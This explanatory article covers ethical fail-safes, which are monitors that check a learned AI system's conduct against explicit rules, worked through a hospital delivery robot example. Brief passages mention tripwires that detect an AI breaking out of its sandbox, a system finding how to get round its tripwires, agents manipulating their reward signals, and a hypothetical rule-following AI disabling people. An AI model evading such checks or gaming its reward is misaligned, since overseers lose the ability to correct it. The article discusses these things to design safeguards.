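# Explicit ethical models as fail-safes for learned AI systems

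## What an ethical fail-safe is and where the idea came from

In engineering, a fail-safe is a mechanism that moves a system to a less harmful condition after something has gone wrong. For example, a train brakes if its driver lets go of the handle. An ethical fail-safe applies this idea to the conduct of an AI system that has learned what to do from data or human ratings. A second component, the monitor, runs alongside the system and contains an explicit ethical model, which is a set of moral rules, duties or principles that people have written in a form a machine can apply to a case. The monitor does not perform the task itself, but observes the running system and reports when it reaches, or is about to reach, an undesirable state, meaning a condition of the system and its surroundings that the ethical model forbids.

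An ethical fail-safe takes its rules from machine ethics, and the system it monitors is usually trained with methods that AI alignment researchers study. Vishwanath and Slavkovik, in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (2025), distinguish the two fields by aim: researchers in machine ethics try to embed ethical theories in AI, while alignment researchers develop techniques that make AI agents behave as people intend.

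### Writing ethics down and learning it

The standard vocabulary comes from *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005), which discussed top-down, bottom-up and hybrid strategies for designing artificial agents that act as if they were moral agents. In a top-down approach, designers encode rules and moral norms before the agent starts any task. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns right and wrong from examples, feedback or experience. Wallach (2007) traced bottom-up approaches to evolutionary theory, developmental psychology and theories of learning, and to the engineering practice of tuning a system until it does what it should.

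No list of rules covers every scenario, and designers who let an agent learn its ethics do not control what it learns. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, add that designers who use learning still have to choose a moral theory. Someone must decide which features of the data the system uses, and a system that uses an action's consequences but not its motive is already biased towards one theory over others.

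"Hybrid" has two meanings that are easily confused. In Wallach and Allen's sense, as Charisi and colleagues report it, a hybrid agent starts with a set of rules or values and then modifies them. Charisi and colleagues also use the word for a system that combines symbolic methods, such as reasoning with explicit rules, with statistical ones, such as machine learning. An ethical fail-safe is a hybrid only in the second sense. Its norms should not adapt to the experience of the system they check, or they will drift towards whatever that system does.

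In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, classifies machines by what they can do with their ethics, regardless of where they got them. Ethical impact agents are machines whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security, such as cash machines that must pay out the right amount and cockpit devices that warn pilots when the ground is near. Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, and can work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, and normal adult humans are the prime example.

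Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit ethical agents may in some cases be only a matter of degree, and that one agent can belong to several classes. A monitor can have an explicit ethical model without being an explicit ethical agent. Its rules are explicit in that anyone can read them, but if it has only a handful of fixed rules, it cannot settle a conflict that its designers did not foresee, and it behaves much more like the cockpit warning. Moor thought that robot builders who aim for merely implicit agents are "content with too little", but an implicit agent may be enough for a component whose only job is to catch a few bad cases.

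### A hospital robot and its ratings

A hospital delivery robot might carry medicine and linen between wards, with a nurse scoring how promptly each load arrives. The robot's designers use these scores to build a learned preference model, also known as a reward model, which learns from human choices, ratings or behaviour to score how much people would favour an outcome. They then train the robot's policy, the rule by which it picks its next action, to earn high scores. Chatbots are trained similarly, with rewards based on human evaluators' choices between alternative answers.

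The model is used partly because feedback from nurses is expensive. It predicts the reward from the state, so it can estimate the reward for episodes that nobody has rated. Richard Mallah lists several versions of this technique in *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), a catalogue of research topics from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of advanced technology.

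The designers would want a second check because the ratings leave things out. Nurses who rate the robot's speed aren't rating where it waits between jobs. If the quickest place to wait is in front of an emergency exit, the score gives the policy no reason to wait anywhere else. The designers could ask the nurses to rate that as well, but then the blocked exit becomes one more term in a sum. If a faster delivery earns 3 points and a blocked exit loses 2, a policy that maximises the total will block the exit for a net gain of 1 point. A separate norm against blocking the exit would rule this out regardless of the score.

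Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) trace the confusion to the word "values", which can mean either people's subjective preferences or ethical principles that someone could reasonably defend. People come to know these in different ways, and a nurse's speed rating is evidence only of preference.

More training does not obviously help either. In *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, the Future of Life Institute expected sophisticated agents to try to manipulate or directly control their reward signals. This problem resembles Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one when somebody optimises for it. The survey also says that learned ethics may be opaque to human inspection, easily misconstrues context, and may overfit, matching its training examples too closely to carry over to new ones. However, the same passage says that learning seems to make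 an objective result easier to reach in limited domains.

An ordinary fault detector would not catch the delivery robot at the exit, because the robot has no fault. In *Disentangling AI Alignment*, Baum (2025) defines the safety of an artificial agent as its robustness against harmful malfunctions in foreseeable and intended uses. Baum then imagines a system that terrorists use to attack critical infrastructure. Because the system never malfunctions, it can be perfectly safe by this definition, even though it is plainly unethical. The delivery robot is a milder case, since it does exactly what its training rewarded.

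Keeping the check separate also has an engineering benefit, because designers who cannot verify the learned policy may still be able to verify the monitor. Charisi and colleagues think that learned components are probably unsuitable for critical systems because they are black boxes. Mathematically specified rules, by contrast, allow formal verification, in which engineers check a system against precise requirements, in some methods across every possible execution. The size of the benefit depends on the monitor's inputs. Charisi and colleagues warn that the black-box problem remains even when only the low-level parts are learned, and a learned camera system that feeds the monitor is such a part.

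### The monitor's loop

Suppose the robot has a monitor with three norms, where a norm is a single obligation, prohibition or permission. The robot must never block an emergency route, must never hand medicine to the wrong patient, and must report any fallen person. The monitor repeats five steps for as long as the robot runs.

1. Observe the state. The monitor reads the robot's position on the hospital map, its camera picture, the scan of a patient's wristband and the contents of its drawer.
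2. Attach labels. A label is a morally relevant fact about the state, such as "the robot is standing in an emergency route" or "a person is lying on the floor". Raw readings contain no such facts, so some procedure has to derive them.
3. Apply the norms. The monitor compares the labels with each norm. "Standing in an emergency route" matches the first prohibition.
4. Give a verdict. Either some norm is violated, and the monitor raises a flag, or none is and the robot carries on.
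5. Respond. The flag sets something off, which may be as mild as an entry in a log or a message to the ward desk, or as forceful as a brake.

Errors can occur at any step, but they occur easily in the second, which turns continuous sensor values into the discrete propositions on which rules operate. Charisi and colleagues point out that there are many ways to do this. The system may label a porter who kneels to tie a shoelace as a "fallen person", which causes a false alarm, a flag where there is no violation. It may also fail to label a patient who collapses behind a linen trolley. If the robot then rolls past, the result is a miss, a violation that goes unflagged.

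The loop also has to handle each norm differently. A blocked corridor clears when the robot moves, so a flag that comes a few seconds late still does some good. A flag raised after the wrong patient has swallowed medicine comes too late, so the monitor has to judge the proposed action before the drawer opens. A breach of the duty to report is an omission, which no single snapshot can show, so the monitor needs a record of when it first attached the label and a deadline after which silence counts as a violation.

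### Flagging an action and choosing one

An ethical model that only flags gives a yes-or-no verdict on each state or action and leaves the choice of an alternative to the policy, a person or some fixed response. For example, the monitor flags the spot by the exit but does not send the robot to the linen room.

Other designs let the ethical model choose the action. Charisi and colleagues describe one that Dennis and others published in 2016. A software agent receives a strict ranking of abstract principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property". External components annotate each available action with the principles it would violate, and the agent selects the least unethical action by that ranking. The ethical governor, which constrains a robot's choices with rules drawn from an ethical theory, is another top-down design. A design that ranks actions can still select one when every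 option is bad, as when a robot must either block a corridor for a moment or abandon an urgent delivery. If both actions broke a norm, a model that only flags violations would flag both without choosing between them.

Still, there is good reason to be wary of ethical models that choose actions. Baum tells a story in which philosophers discover the correct moral theory and engineers load it into every machine. A family sends its robot out for the weekly shopping, and it never returns. Under the theory, helping those in greatest need always takes priority over running errands for the comfortable, so the robots have all left to build wells and distribute medical supplies. Moor similarly complained that Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, might oblige our robots to roam the world preventing harm. The hospital norm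 on fallen people is also a positive duty, but a narrow one. A robot that must report any fallen person can continue its round, whereas one that must prevent falls could spend all night patrolling the wards instead of delivering medicine.

The Future of Life Institute's survey presents a counterargument in its discussion of whether ethics should be a constraint on an agent's actions, a subgoal or the main content of its goals. According to the survey, a constraint seems appropriate for near-term applications such as self-driving cars, but may not be robust enough in a more powerful system. Making ethics the goal might also expose the ethical model to more feedback and improvement, with better results in the long run. The point about feedback is fair, since designers learn little from a monitor that seldom raises a flag. But a constraint is the sensible place to start for a delivery robot,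 which looks much more like a self-driving car than a more powerful system.

### Several sources

The idea has several sources, and no single first statement of it has turned up. Its ingredients appear separately before anyone puts them together.

The alarm is the older part, as Moor's cockpit devices show. In AI safety it appears as the tripwire. The survey, written soon after Stanford announced its One-Hundred Year Study of AI, proposed research on tripwires that would detect an AI system breaking out of the "box", the isolated computing environment in which its makers keep it. The suggested triggers were unexpected use of memory, bandwidth or communication channels, changes by the system to its own software beyond certain limits, and some high-level measure of ability. The suggested responses included automatic shutdown. None of the triggers is a moral violation, and the survey's section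 on ethics treats ethics as a possible constraint without attaching an alarm to it. The survey comes closest to joining the two in a list of questions about agent architectures, which mentions safety mechanisms that would require at least two distinct perspectives on a situation before an agent characterises it. It also notes that a system with access to the source code of its tripwires may discover how to get round them, a difficulty that any such monitor inherits.

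Mallah's landscape, last edited in January 2017, comes much closer. Under "structured and privileged ethical biases", he describes a compromise between specified and learned values. Designers first specify core values and keep them firm. The system then learns derivative values, preferences and actions on top of these, and some mechanism evaluates what it has learned against the core. Each layer is more malleable than the one beneath it. In the hospital example, the three norms would form the core, and the preference for speed would belong to a layer above. Mallah cites earlier work for the scheme, which is another reason not to call him its originator.

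He also gives the core values triggers, which tell the agent when those values are under adversarial pressure or attack. Data that pushes against the values is treated as suspect. The hospital's monitor instead flags the robot's own conduct. In the landscape, a tripwire is a plausible vulnerability that designers plant so that an agent gives itself away by exploiting it. The landscape also contains an early account of how an ethical fail-safe might fail under load. In a "norm denial of service", an agent commits a sustained series of violations, and the mechanisms that should correct each one cannot keep up.

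Charisi and colleagues, a group of philosophers and engineers who had spent a week at a seminar, proposed three modular designs later the same year. The first divides decisions by the principle at stake, so that pre-programmed rules govern anything that might kill a person and preferences learned from the system's owner govern questions of autonomy. The second divides them by context, so that the system uses learned methods by default but must follow explicit rules in situations that its designers specify in advance. In the third, the system learns to recognise the ethical implications of its actions, then uses them to follow an ethical theory that its designers have implemented. This closely resembles steps two and three of the monitor's loop, where learned labels feed written norms, but here the theory helps to choose the action and no separate monitor checks the system. All three designs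 were recommendations, and Charisi and colleagues knew of no hybrid ethical reasoning system that anyone had implemented.

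## Writing moral rules that a machine can check

The hospital robot's three norms are English sentences, and an ordinary program cannot compare a set of labels with them. A language model can check conduct against a policy written in plain prose, but any other monitor needs norms with an exact test for violation. Designers can write such norms in four main forms: a list of forbidden states, temporal logic, deontic logic and a ranking of principles. The norm against blocking an emergency route can be written in all four, but its meaning differs slightly in each.

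### Forbidden states and deadlines

Each entry in a list of forbidden states is a combination of labels, and the monitor flags any state that matches an entry. The entry for the emergency route could be "in emergency route AND stationary". The robot has to cross emergency routes to reach the wards, and without the "stationary" label the monitor would flag every crossing.

Designers can forbid actions in the same way. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) contains a formula for the rule that no action in a plan may be intrinsically bad. The formula joins the statement ¬Bad(a), "a is not bad", for every action a in the plan. If lying counts as bad, the formula is false for any plan that includes a lie, and the program can output Bad(lying) as the reason for rejecting the plan.

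Lists are easy to read and quick to check, but the monitor evaluates only one moment at a time. It flags a robot that pauses for a second to let a trolley past the same way it flags one parked for the night. It also cannot detect a failure to report a fall, because an omission is not visible in a single snapshot.

Temporal logic adds operators such as "always" and "within k steps" to ordinary logic, so that a formula describes a whole sequence of states. Two patterns cover most of what the hospital needs:

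- always not p
- always, if p, then q within k steps

The first pattern turns an entry in the list into a rule about the whole run. The second can express a more tolerant version of the same norm, which requires the robot to leave an emergency route within 30 steps whenever it is stationary there. The second pattern can also express the duty to report a fall. If the label "a person has fallen" appears at step 100 and k is 20, the monitor starts a countdown. A report at step 112 cancels the countdown, but if no report has arrived by the end of step 120, the monitor raises a flag. The norm needs a deadline because the monitor could never flag a violation if a report were only required "eventually".

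Even this simple rule can fail. Suppose a second patient falls at step 105. If the label is only "a person has fallen", the report at step 112 about the first patient cancels the countdown for both. The designers need a separate label and countdown for each patient, so the monitor must tell patients apart.

Temporal logic is also unhelpful once a rule has been broken. If the robot blocks the exit even once, "always not blocking" is false for that whole run. The formula can't distinguish between the robot moving off and alerting the ward desk and the robot standing there until morning, although the difference matters a great deal to the hospital.

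### Duties after a violation

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, adds an operator O, where O(p) means that p ought to be the case. An act is forbidden if its absence is obligatory, and permitted if it is not forbidden. In the standard version, O(p) is true when p holds in every ideal situation, meaning one in which nobody has breached a duty. If b stands for "the robot blocks an emergency route", the rule against doing so is O(¬b). This formula can remain true while the robot is blocking the route, because it describes what ought to happen, whereas "always not b" would be false.

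Real norms have exceptions. For example, a firefighter may order the robot to stand in a doorway and hold it open. Designers can write the exception into the norm, as in "if no firefighter has ordered it, O(¬b)", but the condition grows with every new exception. They can instead write the exception as a separate rule that overrides the general one. In *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours*, Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023) give the example of "Thou shalt not kill" and a rule that permits killing in self-defence, and note that the second rule must define when it takes precedence. Separate rules stay short, but reading one alone isn't enough to know what the robot has to do.

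A duty that arises only after a violation is harder to write, and the standard illustration is a puzzle named after the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Let a stand for "the robot sends an obstruction alert". The hospital wants alerts when an exit is blocked and no false alerts otherwise, so its designers write down three norms and one fact:

1. The robot ought not to block the route: O(¬b).
2. It ought to be that, if the robot does not block the route, it sends no alert: O(¬b → ¬a).
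3. If the robot blocks the route, it ought to send an alert: b → O(a).
4. The robot blocks the route: b.

These lines all sound sensible, but they give the robot contradictory obligations, which standard deontic logic does not allow. The first two together imply O(¬a), meaning the robot must not send the alert, because in every ideal situation the route is clear and the robot therefore sends no alert. The last two imply O(a), meaning the robot must send it.

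Rewriting the third line as O(b → a), the same form as the second, removes the contradiction but makes the duty useless. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, and b is false in every ideal situation. The first line alone therefore implies O(b → a), but it also implies "it ought to be that, if the robot blocks the route, it locks its wheels and stays there".

The usual fix is a conditional obligation, O(a | b), which means that a ought to be the case given b. To evaluate it, logicians rank situations from best to worst and check whether a is true in the best situations where b is true. A clear route with no alert ranks highest, a blocked route with an alert lower, and a blocked route with no alert lower still. Once the route is blocked, the best remaining situation is one with an alert, so O(a | b) holds. The original duty not to block the route also still holds,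 without contradiction.

A designer who needs only flags can get much of this from temporal logic, with one formula for "always not b" and another for "always, if b, then a within 10 steps". A robot that blocks the exit (b) but sends the alert (a) in time breaks only the first rule, while one that blocks it and sends no alert breaks both. However, the second formula doesn't mark sending the alert as worse than keeping the exit clear. A robot scored on that formula alone would pass even if it blocked exits all day, as long as it sent the alert each time.

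### Choosing the least bad option

The agent described earlier that selects the least unethical action uses ranked principles. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) built this approach in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* for cases in which every plan may be bad. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) repeats the 2016 definitions. A principle has the form Eφ, where φ is an ordinary logical formula, and means that the agent considers it unethical to cause or allow φ to be false. The designers rank a finite set of principles by how bad it is to violate each, with ties allowed.

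Their example is an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. Harming people is the gravest violation, then harming animals, then damaging the aircraft, then damaging property. The aircraft may have up to four places to land. Landing in an empty field violates no principle, landing on an empty public road or in a field under power lines puts property at risk, and landing in a field with people in it puts them at risk. The agent prefers plans with fewer and less grave violations, so it chooses the empty field if there is one and the field with people only if there is nowhere else to land.

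The researchers used a model checker, a program that examines every possible execution of a model, to check every combination of these landing sites. They confirmed, for example, that the aircraft would land on the road only if no empty field was available. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes the general property they verified, which is that if the agent selects a plan that violates a principle, all the other available plans were worse. A monitor could test for the same property and flag the robot whenever it picked a worse plan than necessary.

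For the hospital robot, the principle is E(¬b), and its place in the order matters as much as its content. The designers might put it below "do not harm a patient" and above "do not deliver late". However, Dennis and colleagues guarantee only that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". If the planner that annotated the plans had overlooked the people in the field, the agent would have landed among them without contradicting the proof.

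### When two norms conflict

Suppose a patient falls in a wing where the robot's radio works in only one place, directly in front of the emergency exit. The robot can stop there to report the fall, or it can keep the exit clear and miss the deadline for the report.

With a list of forbidden states, the monitor flags the robot if it stops at the exit but has no entry that could flag its silence, so the exit rule takes priority without anyone having decided that it should. If the rules are written in temporal logic, the robot cannot satisfy both formulas, and the monitor flags whichever one it breaks. The designers may find this conflict early if their model of the hospital includes radio coverage, because a model checker can search it for situations in which the robot cannot follow every rule. They can then change a rule or install a second transmitter.

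Standard deontic logic does worse. The robot ought to report the fall, and reporting it requires blocking the exit, so the robot ought to block the exit. But it also ought not to block the exit, and in this logic the two obligations contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the robot is obliged to do everything. Designers who use deontic logic therefore need some way to prioritize norms, which brings their approach close to ranked principles.

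Under the ranking above, the robot blocks the exit because failing to report the fall would allow harm to a patient, which is more serious than an obstruction. A duty that applies after a violation can then require the robot to tell the desk where it is standing and to leave as soon as it has made the report.

This conflict differs from a missing exception because neither norm is wrong. Chaput and colleagues give the example of a drone that can intercept only one of two missiles, one heading for a hospital and the other for a military building. The rules to protect lives and to protect the country's defences conflict only when circumstances make it impossible to follow both. In Ethicaa, an earlier system they describe, the agent discards every action that is unethical under its highest-priority principle, then applies the next principle to the rest, and so on until one action is left.

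A priority order ignores the amount of harm. If patients always come before property, a slight bruise to a patient outweighs any amount of damage to the building. GenEth, one of the systems that Dennis and Fisher survey, takes these amounts into account. It scores two options on each ethical feature, such as privacy or patient safety, and calculates the differences. It then uses inequalities learned from ethicists' decisions to determine which option is preferable. This method makes finer distinctions, but a hospital manager can check a list of four principles far more easily than a set of inequalities over several dimensions.

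### Where a norm gets its authority

None of these forms helps the designers decide which norms to write. They could try to learn the norms by watching what hospital staff do around emergency exits. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that such observation can never justify a norm by itself. A normative conclusion, one about what someone ought to do, needs at least one normative premise to fully support it. "Few people tell the truth" does not support "not telling the truth is ethical". Likewise, the fact that porters leave trolleys in front of exits does not make it acceptable for robots to park there.

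Kim, Donaldson and Hooker find two faults in filling the gap with a general premise such as "machines ought to have our values", though they accept that it makes the argument valid. Most people cheat a little, so a machine that imitated them would cheat too. The premise also defeats itself, because people do not want all the values they observe in others. Asking people to vote does not solve the problem either, and they cite a Pennsylvania convention that decided by 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote.

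The argument is about what justifies a learned norm, and it doesn't address how often such norms are right. One of their examples is a robot wheelchair that learned a good rule, keeping to the right, by watching pedestrians. They reply that this worked because the researchers had chosen a place where people behaved well. On a crowded New York street, the same method would have produced what they call a "demon wheelchair". Somebody has to judge which behaviour is worth copying, and that judgement supplies the normative premise.

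In their 2021 paper, Kim and colleagues use ethical principles to determine what would have to be true for an action to be right, and observation, possibly with machine learning, to determine whether it is true. Their method begins with an action plan, written C(a) ⇒ₐ A(a), where a is an agent, C(a) is its reasons and A(a) is its action. The arrow means that the agent takes those reasons as justifying that action. A plan must satisfy all three principles to be ethical.

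The generalisation principle requires that the agent's reasons be consistent with everyone acting on the same reasons. In quantified modal logic, which has symbols for "all", "possible" and "necessary", the condition is:

◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

P(S) means that S is physically possible, and ◇ₐ S means that agent a can rationally believe S. The formula requires that a can rationally believe it is physically possible for everybody to adopt the plan while a's reasons still apply and a carries out the action.

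One of their examples is an ambulance. The reason C is that the ambulance can reach its destination sooner by using its siren and lights, and the action A is to use them. If the ambulance is autonomous, the agent is the designer of its software. Putting C and A into the formula produces a test proposition, a factual claim that must be true for the plan to be ethical. Here the claim is that sirens and lights could still speed up an ambulance if every ambulance used them on every trip, emergency or not. Designers can look for evidence on how drivers would react. If most drivers would learn to ignore the sirens, C would no longer hold, so the test proposition is false and the plan is unethical. A plan with the further reason that a patient is in danger would presumably pass, because sirens would remain rare enough to work.

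The utility principle requires that a plan produce at least as much total expected benefit as any alternative that satisfies the other two principles. Let E be the set of those alternatives, and let u(A) be the net benefit that action A can be expected to bring to everyone affected in the agent's circumstances. In a shortened notation, the condition is:

◇ₐ ( for every A′ in E, u(A) ≥ u(A′) )

Local custom can change whether an action passes the test. For example, pulling into traffic without waiting for a gap may be acceptable where other drivers expect it, but it fails where it would cause accidents.

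The autonomy principle forbids a plan that conflicts with another agent's ethical plan, unless that agent has given informed consent. Two plans are compatible if the acting agent can rationally believe either that both actions could happen or that the reasons for them could never apply together. Pulling a pedestrian back from an unseen car therefore does not violate the principle, since the pedestrian planned to cross only if no car was coming. The hospital's norm on emergency exits would also follow from this principle. A robot that stays parked in front of an exit prevents patients from carrying out a plan to leave that way in a fire, and the reasons for both plans could easily apply at once.

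This test depends on what is possible, so it can give odd results when what matters is how likely an outcome is. Kim and colleagues consider a driver who must either brake hard, with another car close behind, or hit a pedestrian who has dashed into the road. Braking passes the test because the car behind might stop in time, even if that is improbable. Not braking fails because nobody could rationally believe it compatible with the pedestrian's plans. Most people would agree that the driver should brake, but by this reasoning the verdict would be the same even if braking were almost certain to cause a fatal crash with the car behind.

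The method also needs a system whose reasons for acting are stated. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the part of an AI system that makes ethically relevant decisions would have to consist of rules. The delivery robot's learned policy contains no action plans to examine, so in an ethical fail-safe the method is better suited to vetting the monitor's norms before anyone installs them. Its authority would still depend on the three principles, which the 2021 paper explains but does not try to defend in detail. The argument about "is" and "ought" shows that designers need a normative starting point, but not that they should choose these principles.

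### Can anyone write morality down?

Kim and colleagues hold that moral reasoning is fundamentally rule-based, but many philosophers disagree. One tradition, going back to Aristotle, holds that a wise person sees what a situation requires and that no finite set of rules could reproduce this ability. Moral particularists add that a feature that counts against an action in one case may count in its favour in another. For example, it is wrong for a robot to stand still in a doorway when people are trying to get out, but right when it is holding the door for someone in a wheelchair. Kim and colleagues answer that a rule-based theory need not treat every case alike, and that particularists readily grant that people use rules when they reason about morality.

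In *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics*, Cook (2023) discusses what he calls the "technical manual objection", inspired by the philosopher Julia Annas's work. The objection is that top-down designers treat ethical decisions as a matter of following instructions, like those in a computer manual, and that it is reasonable to doubt the wisdom of anyone who approaches ethics this way. Cook replies that the objection succeeds only against machines with certain kinds of goals. He considers top-down methods reasonable where ethical questions have fairly uncontroversial answers, and prefers them there because people can predict what the machine will do and examine how it reached its decision.

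That defence suits a fail-safe better than it suits a machine that is supposed to be wise. The monitor needs only rules such as "robots should not block fire exits", not an account of how to live well. A crude rule also does less damage when it flags a case for a nurse to check than when it controls the robot directly.

However, a formal rule may fail to produce the right answer even when everyone agrees what that answer is. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that they programmed with the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. One of its conditions is that a bad consequence may never be the means to a good one. The house was on fire at night, and nobody would dispute that it should turn on the lights so that people could see their way out. The designers had given people's safety a value of 10 and the lights a value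 of −1, because lights use electricity. The overall balance was positive, but the lights were a slightly bad consequence and also the means of escape, so the program classified the evacuation as impermissible.

The lights also break a second condition as the paper states it, because the system intends them to be on and every intended consequence must have a value of at least zero. Dennis and Fisher had not fully grasped the doctrine's conditions when they wrote the model, and their co-authors on the original system could not agree on how to fix it. They now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights, which would remove it from the chain that leads to safety.

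They conclude that people's approval of a set of explicit rules does not make those rules correct. Designers should verify that the program follows its ethical theory, and should separately test the rules against scenarios with a known right answer, such as "the house always evacuates in a fire, by day or night". The smart home passes the first check but fails the second. It also supports Cook's point about scrutiny, because the designers could trace the failure to a single condition. If a learned model had given the wrong answer, they would have had much less idea why.

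Another complaint is that fixed rules go out of date. Chaput and colleagues consider this a serious weakness of top-down systems, since social norms change, and they report that only one of ten approaches in a survey by Nallur could keep learning. For a fail-safe, this is more of a maintenance problem. The monitor's norms should not change to match the robot's behaviour, but the hospital can revise them every year.

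### Moral rules and safe behaviour

A set of rules can follow a respectable moral theory and still be dangerous. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro, 2024) distinguishes moral AI systems, which act on rules with a reasonable claim to be called ethical, from safe ones, which do not unduly harm or endanger people. An abusive chatbot that can reach only a few researchers who are not bothered by it is safe but not moral. A system that sacrifices many human test subjects for the greatest expected benefit may be following a serious moral theory, but it is not safe.

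Deontology, the family of theories based on duties and prohibitions, looks like the best hope for having both, because so many of its rules forbid harm. D'Alessandro argues that these rules are less reassuring than they seem. Many deontologists believe that the reasons against causing harm are much stronger than the reasons for providing an equal benefit. Creating a person causes both pain and pleasure, so on this view having children is wrong unless the pleasure is far greater. A powerful machine that reasoned this way might aim for human extinction.

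Such a machine need not kill anyone. Most deontologists think that a person may not commit a wrong just to prevent other people from committing more wrongs. But some believe that an agent should prevent its own future wrongs, even if that requires a smaller wrong now. A system that followed this rule and expected people to use it to create vast numbers of new beings might try to disable those people first, or persuade them to stop having children. Other versions of deontology bring different risks. If numbers do not count morally, one proposal for choosing between groups is a weighted coin toss. In a choice between human extinction and the loss of half the population, the odds against extinction would be only two to one.

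These scenarios require a very capable system that acts on whatever its theory implies. D'Alessandro observes that if most people found that their favourite theory recommended extinction, they would take this as evidence against the theory, and that nobody can count on a machine to do the same. The hospital's monitor does not derive new duties from its three norms, so it is very unlikely to conclude that childbirth is wrong. But it has a smaller version of the same problem. The philosophers Mogensen and MacAskill, whom D'Alessandro discusses, argue that common deontological principles imply a duty to do as little as possible, since almost any action may lead to harm. Likewise, a delivery robot that never leaves its charger satisfies every prohibition, because it blocks no exits and gives nobody the wrong medicine, but it leaves patients waiting for their drugs.

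When morality and safety conflict over catastrophic risks, D'Alessandro would put safety first, because safety measures are usually reversible, unlike extinction. We also cannot be sure that a system has the right moral principles or applies them correctly, and there may be no true moral principles. Even if there are, we may have good non-moral reasons not to follow them, or may resist them out of loyalty to our own species.

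An obvious solution is to add absolute prohibitions to the moral rules the system follows, which is very close to the design of an ethical fail-safe. D'Alessandro objects that nobody has found an uncontroversial way to apply absolute prohibitions to actions whose outcomes are uncertain. Almost every action has some chance of causing serious harm, so a rule against any such chance would forbid almost everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a related problem, in which tiny probabilities of violating a very weighty constraint dominate every decision.

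The designers have to set a threshold instead. They might allow the robot to hand over medicine if it is at least 99.9% sure of the patient's identity. A robot that made 500 handovers a day at exactly that level of certainty would give medicine to the wrong person about once every two days. Any threshold is also somewhat arbitrary, and it does not help the robot choose between two actions that both fail to meet it. D’Alessandro's example is a forced choice between a thousand deaths and human extinction, in which a system must be able to recognise that the first is less bad. A monitor with absolute prohibitions therefore still needs a way to rank the options when all of them break a prohibition.

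## Recognising morally relevant facts

A norm applies only to labels, so the hospital's rule about falls has no effect until some component labels the state "a person has fallen". Some labels are easy to compute. For example, a programmer can write a test by hand that uses the robot's position and a floor plan to check whether it is standing in an emergency route. But a fallen person can be any size, in any posture and half under a blanket, so designers normally train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort its inputs into categories. The monitor then applies top-down rules to facts identified bottom-up, and it inherits the classifier's mistakes even if engineers have verified every rule.

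### From camera image to verdict

Suppose a patient is lying in a corridor, partly hidden by a linen trolley, when the robot's camera takes a picture. A typical system first searches the picture for people and gives each candidate a confidence score. If a candidate's score is high enough, a second model estimates the probability that this person has fallen. If that probability is high enough, the system attaches the label, and the monitor starts the countdown for a report.

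*TaFall* (2026) describes a detector of this kind that uses heat-sensing cameras, with a threshold of 0.5 for the presence of a person and 95% for a fall. If only a patient's legs stuck out from behind the trolley, the system might score the presence of a person at 0.4 and discard the picture before the second model checked for a fall. The monitor would receive no label, so it would flag no violation, and its log would look the same as for an empty corridor. Lower thresholds would catch more of these patients, but would also mistake more coats and laundry bags for people.

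The training examples are another source of error. Researchers can't ask frail people to fall over, so they mostly film actors. *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (2026) used performers much younger than the people such a system is for, and notes that older people's falls are slower, more varied, and often happen at night or beside furniture. The laboratory performers also got up within seconds, so the model treated several falls as deliberate.

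*OmniFall* (Schneider, Marinov and colleagues, 2025) combined eight staged datasets with synthetic videos and tested models on footage of real accidents. Models without special training recognised the fall itself about as well as specially trained ones, but they kept confusing "fallen" with "lying". For the delivery robot, this is a worse mistake than missing the fall itself, because the robot will usually arrive after the fall, in a building full of people lying down. Training on synthetic scenes of people who had already fallen helped substantially.

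A correct label can also arrive too late. If a patient falls at step 100 and the classifier recognises it at step 115, a 20-step deadline expires at step 135 instead of step 120. A robot that reports the fall at step 130 is ten steps late, but the monitor does not flag it.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a very accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Its sensitivity is the share of undesirable states that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable states that it leaves alone. Suppose both are 99%, and 1 state in 10,000 is undesirable. Over a million states, the expected numbers are:

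| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undesirable | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The monitor raises 10,098 flags, of which 99 (about 1%) are correct. It catches nearly every violation, but acceptable states outnumber undesirable ones so heavily that wrongly flagging 1% of them produces 9,999 false flags.

In general, let p be the share of states that are undesirable, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, which is 1 minus the specificity. The share of flags that are correct is:

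ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

For half the flags to be correct, the two terms in the denominator must be equal:

f = ps / (1 − p) = (0.0001 × 0.99) / 0.9999 ≈ 0.000099

The monitor must therefore raise no more than about one false alarm per 10,100 acceptable states, roughly a hundredth of its original rate. For nine flags in ten to be correct, the limit would be one in about 91,000. Better sensitivity would barely help. With the false-alarm rate still at 1%, catching every violation would raise the share of correct flags only from 0.98% to 0.99%.

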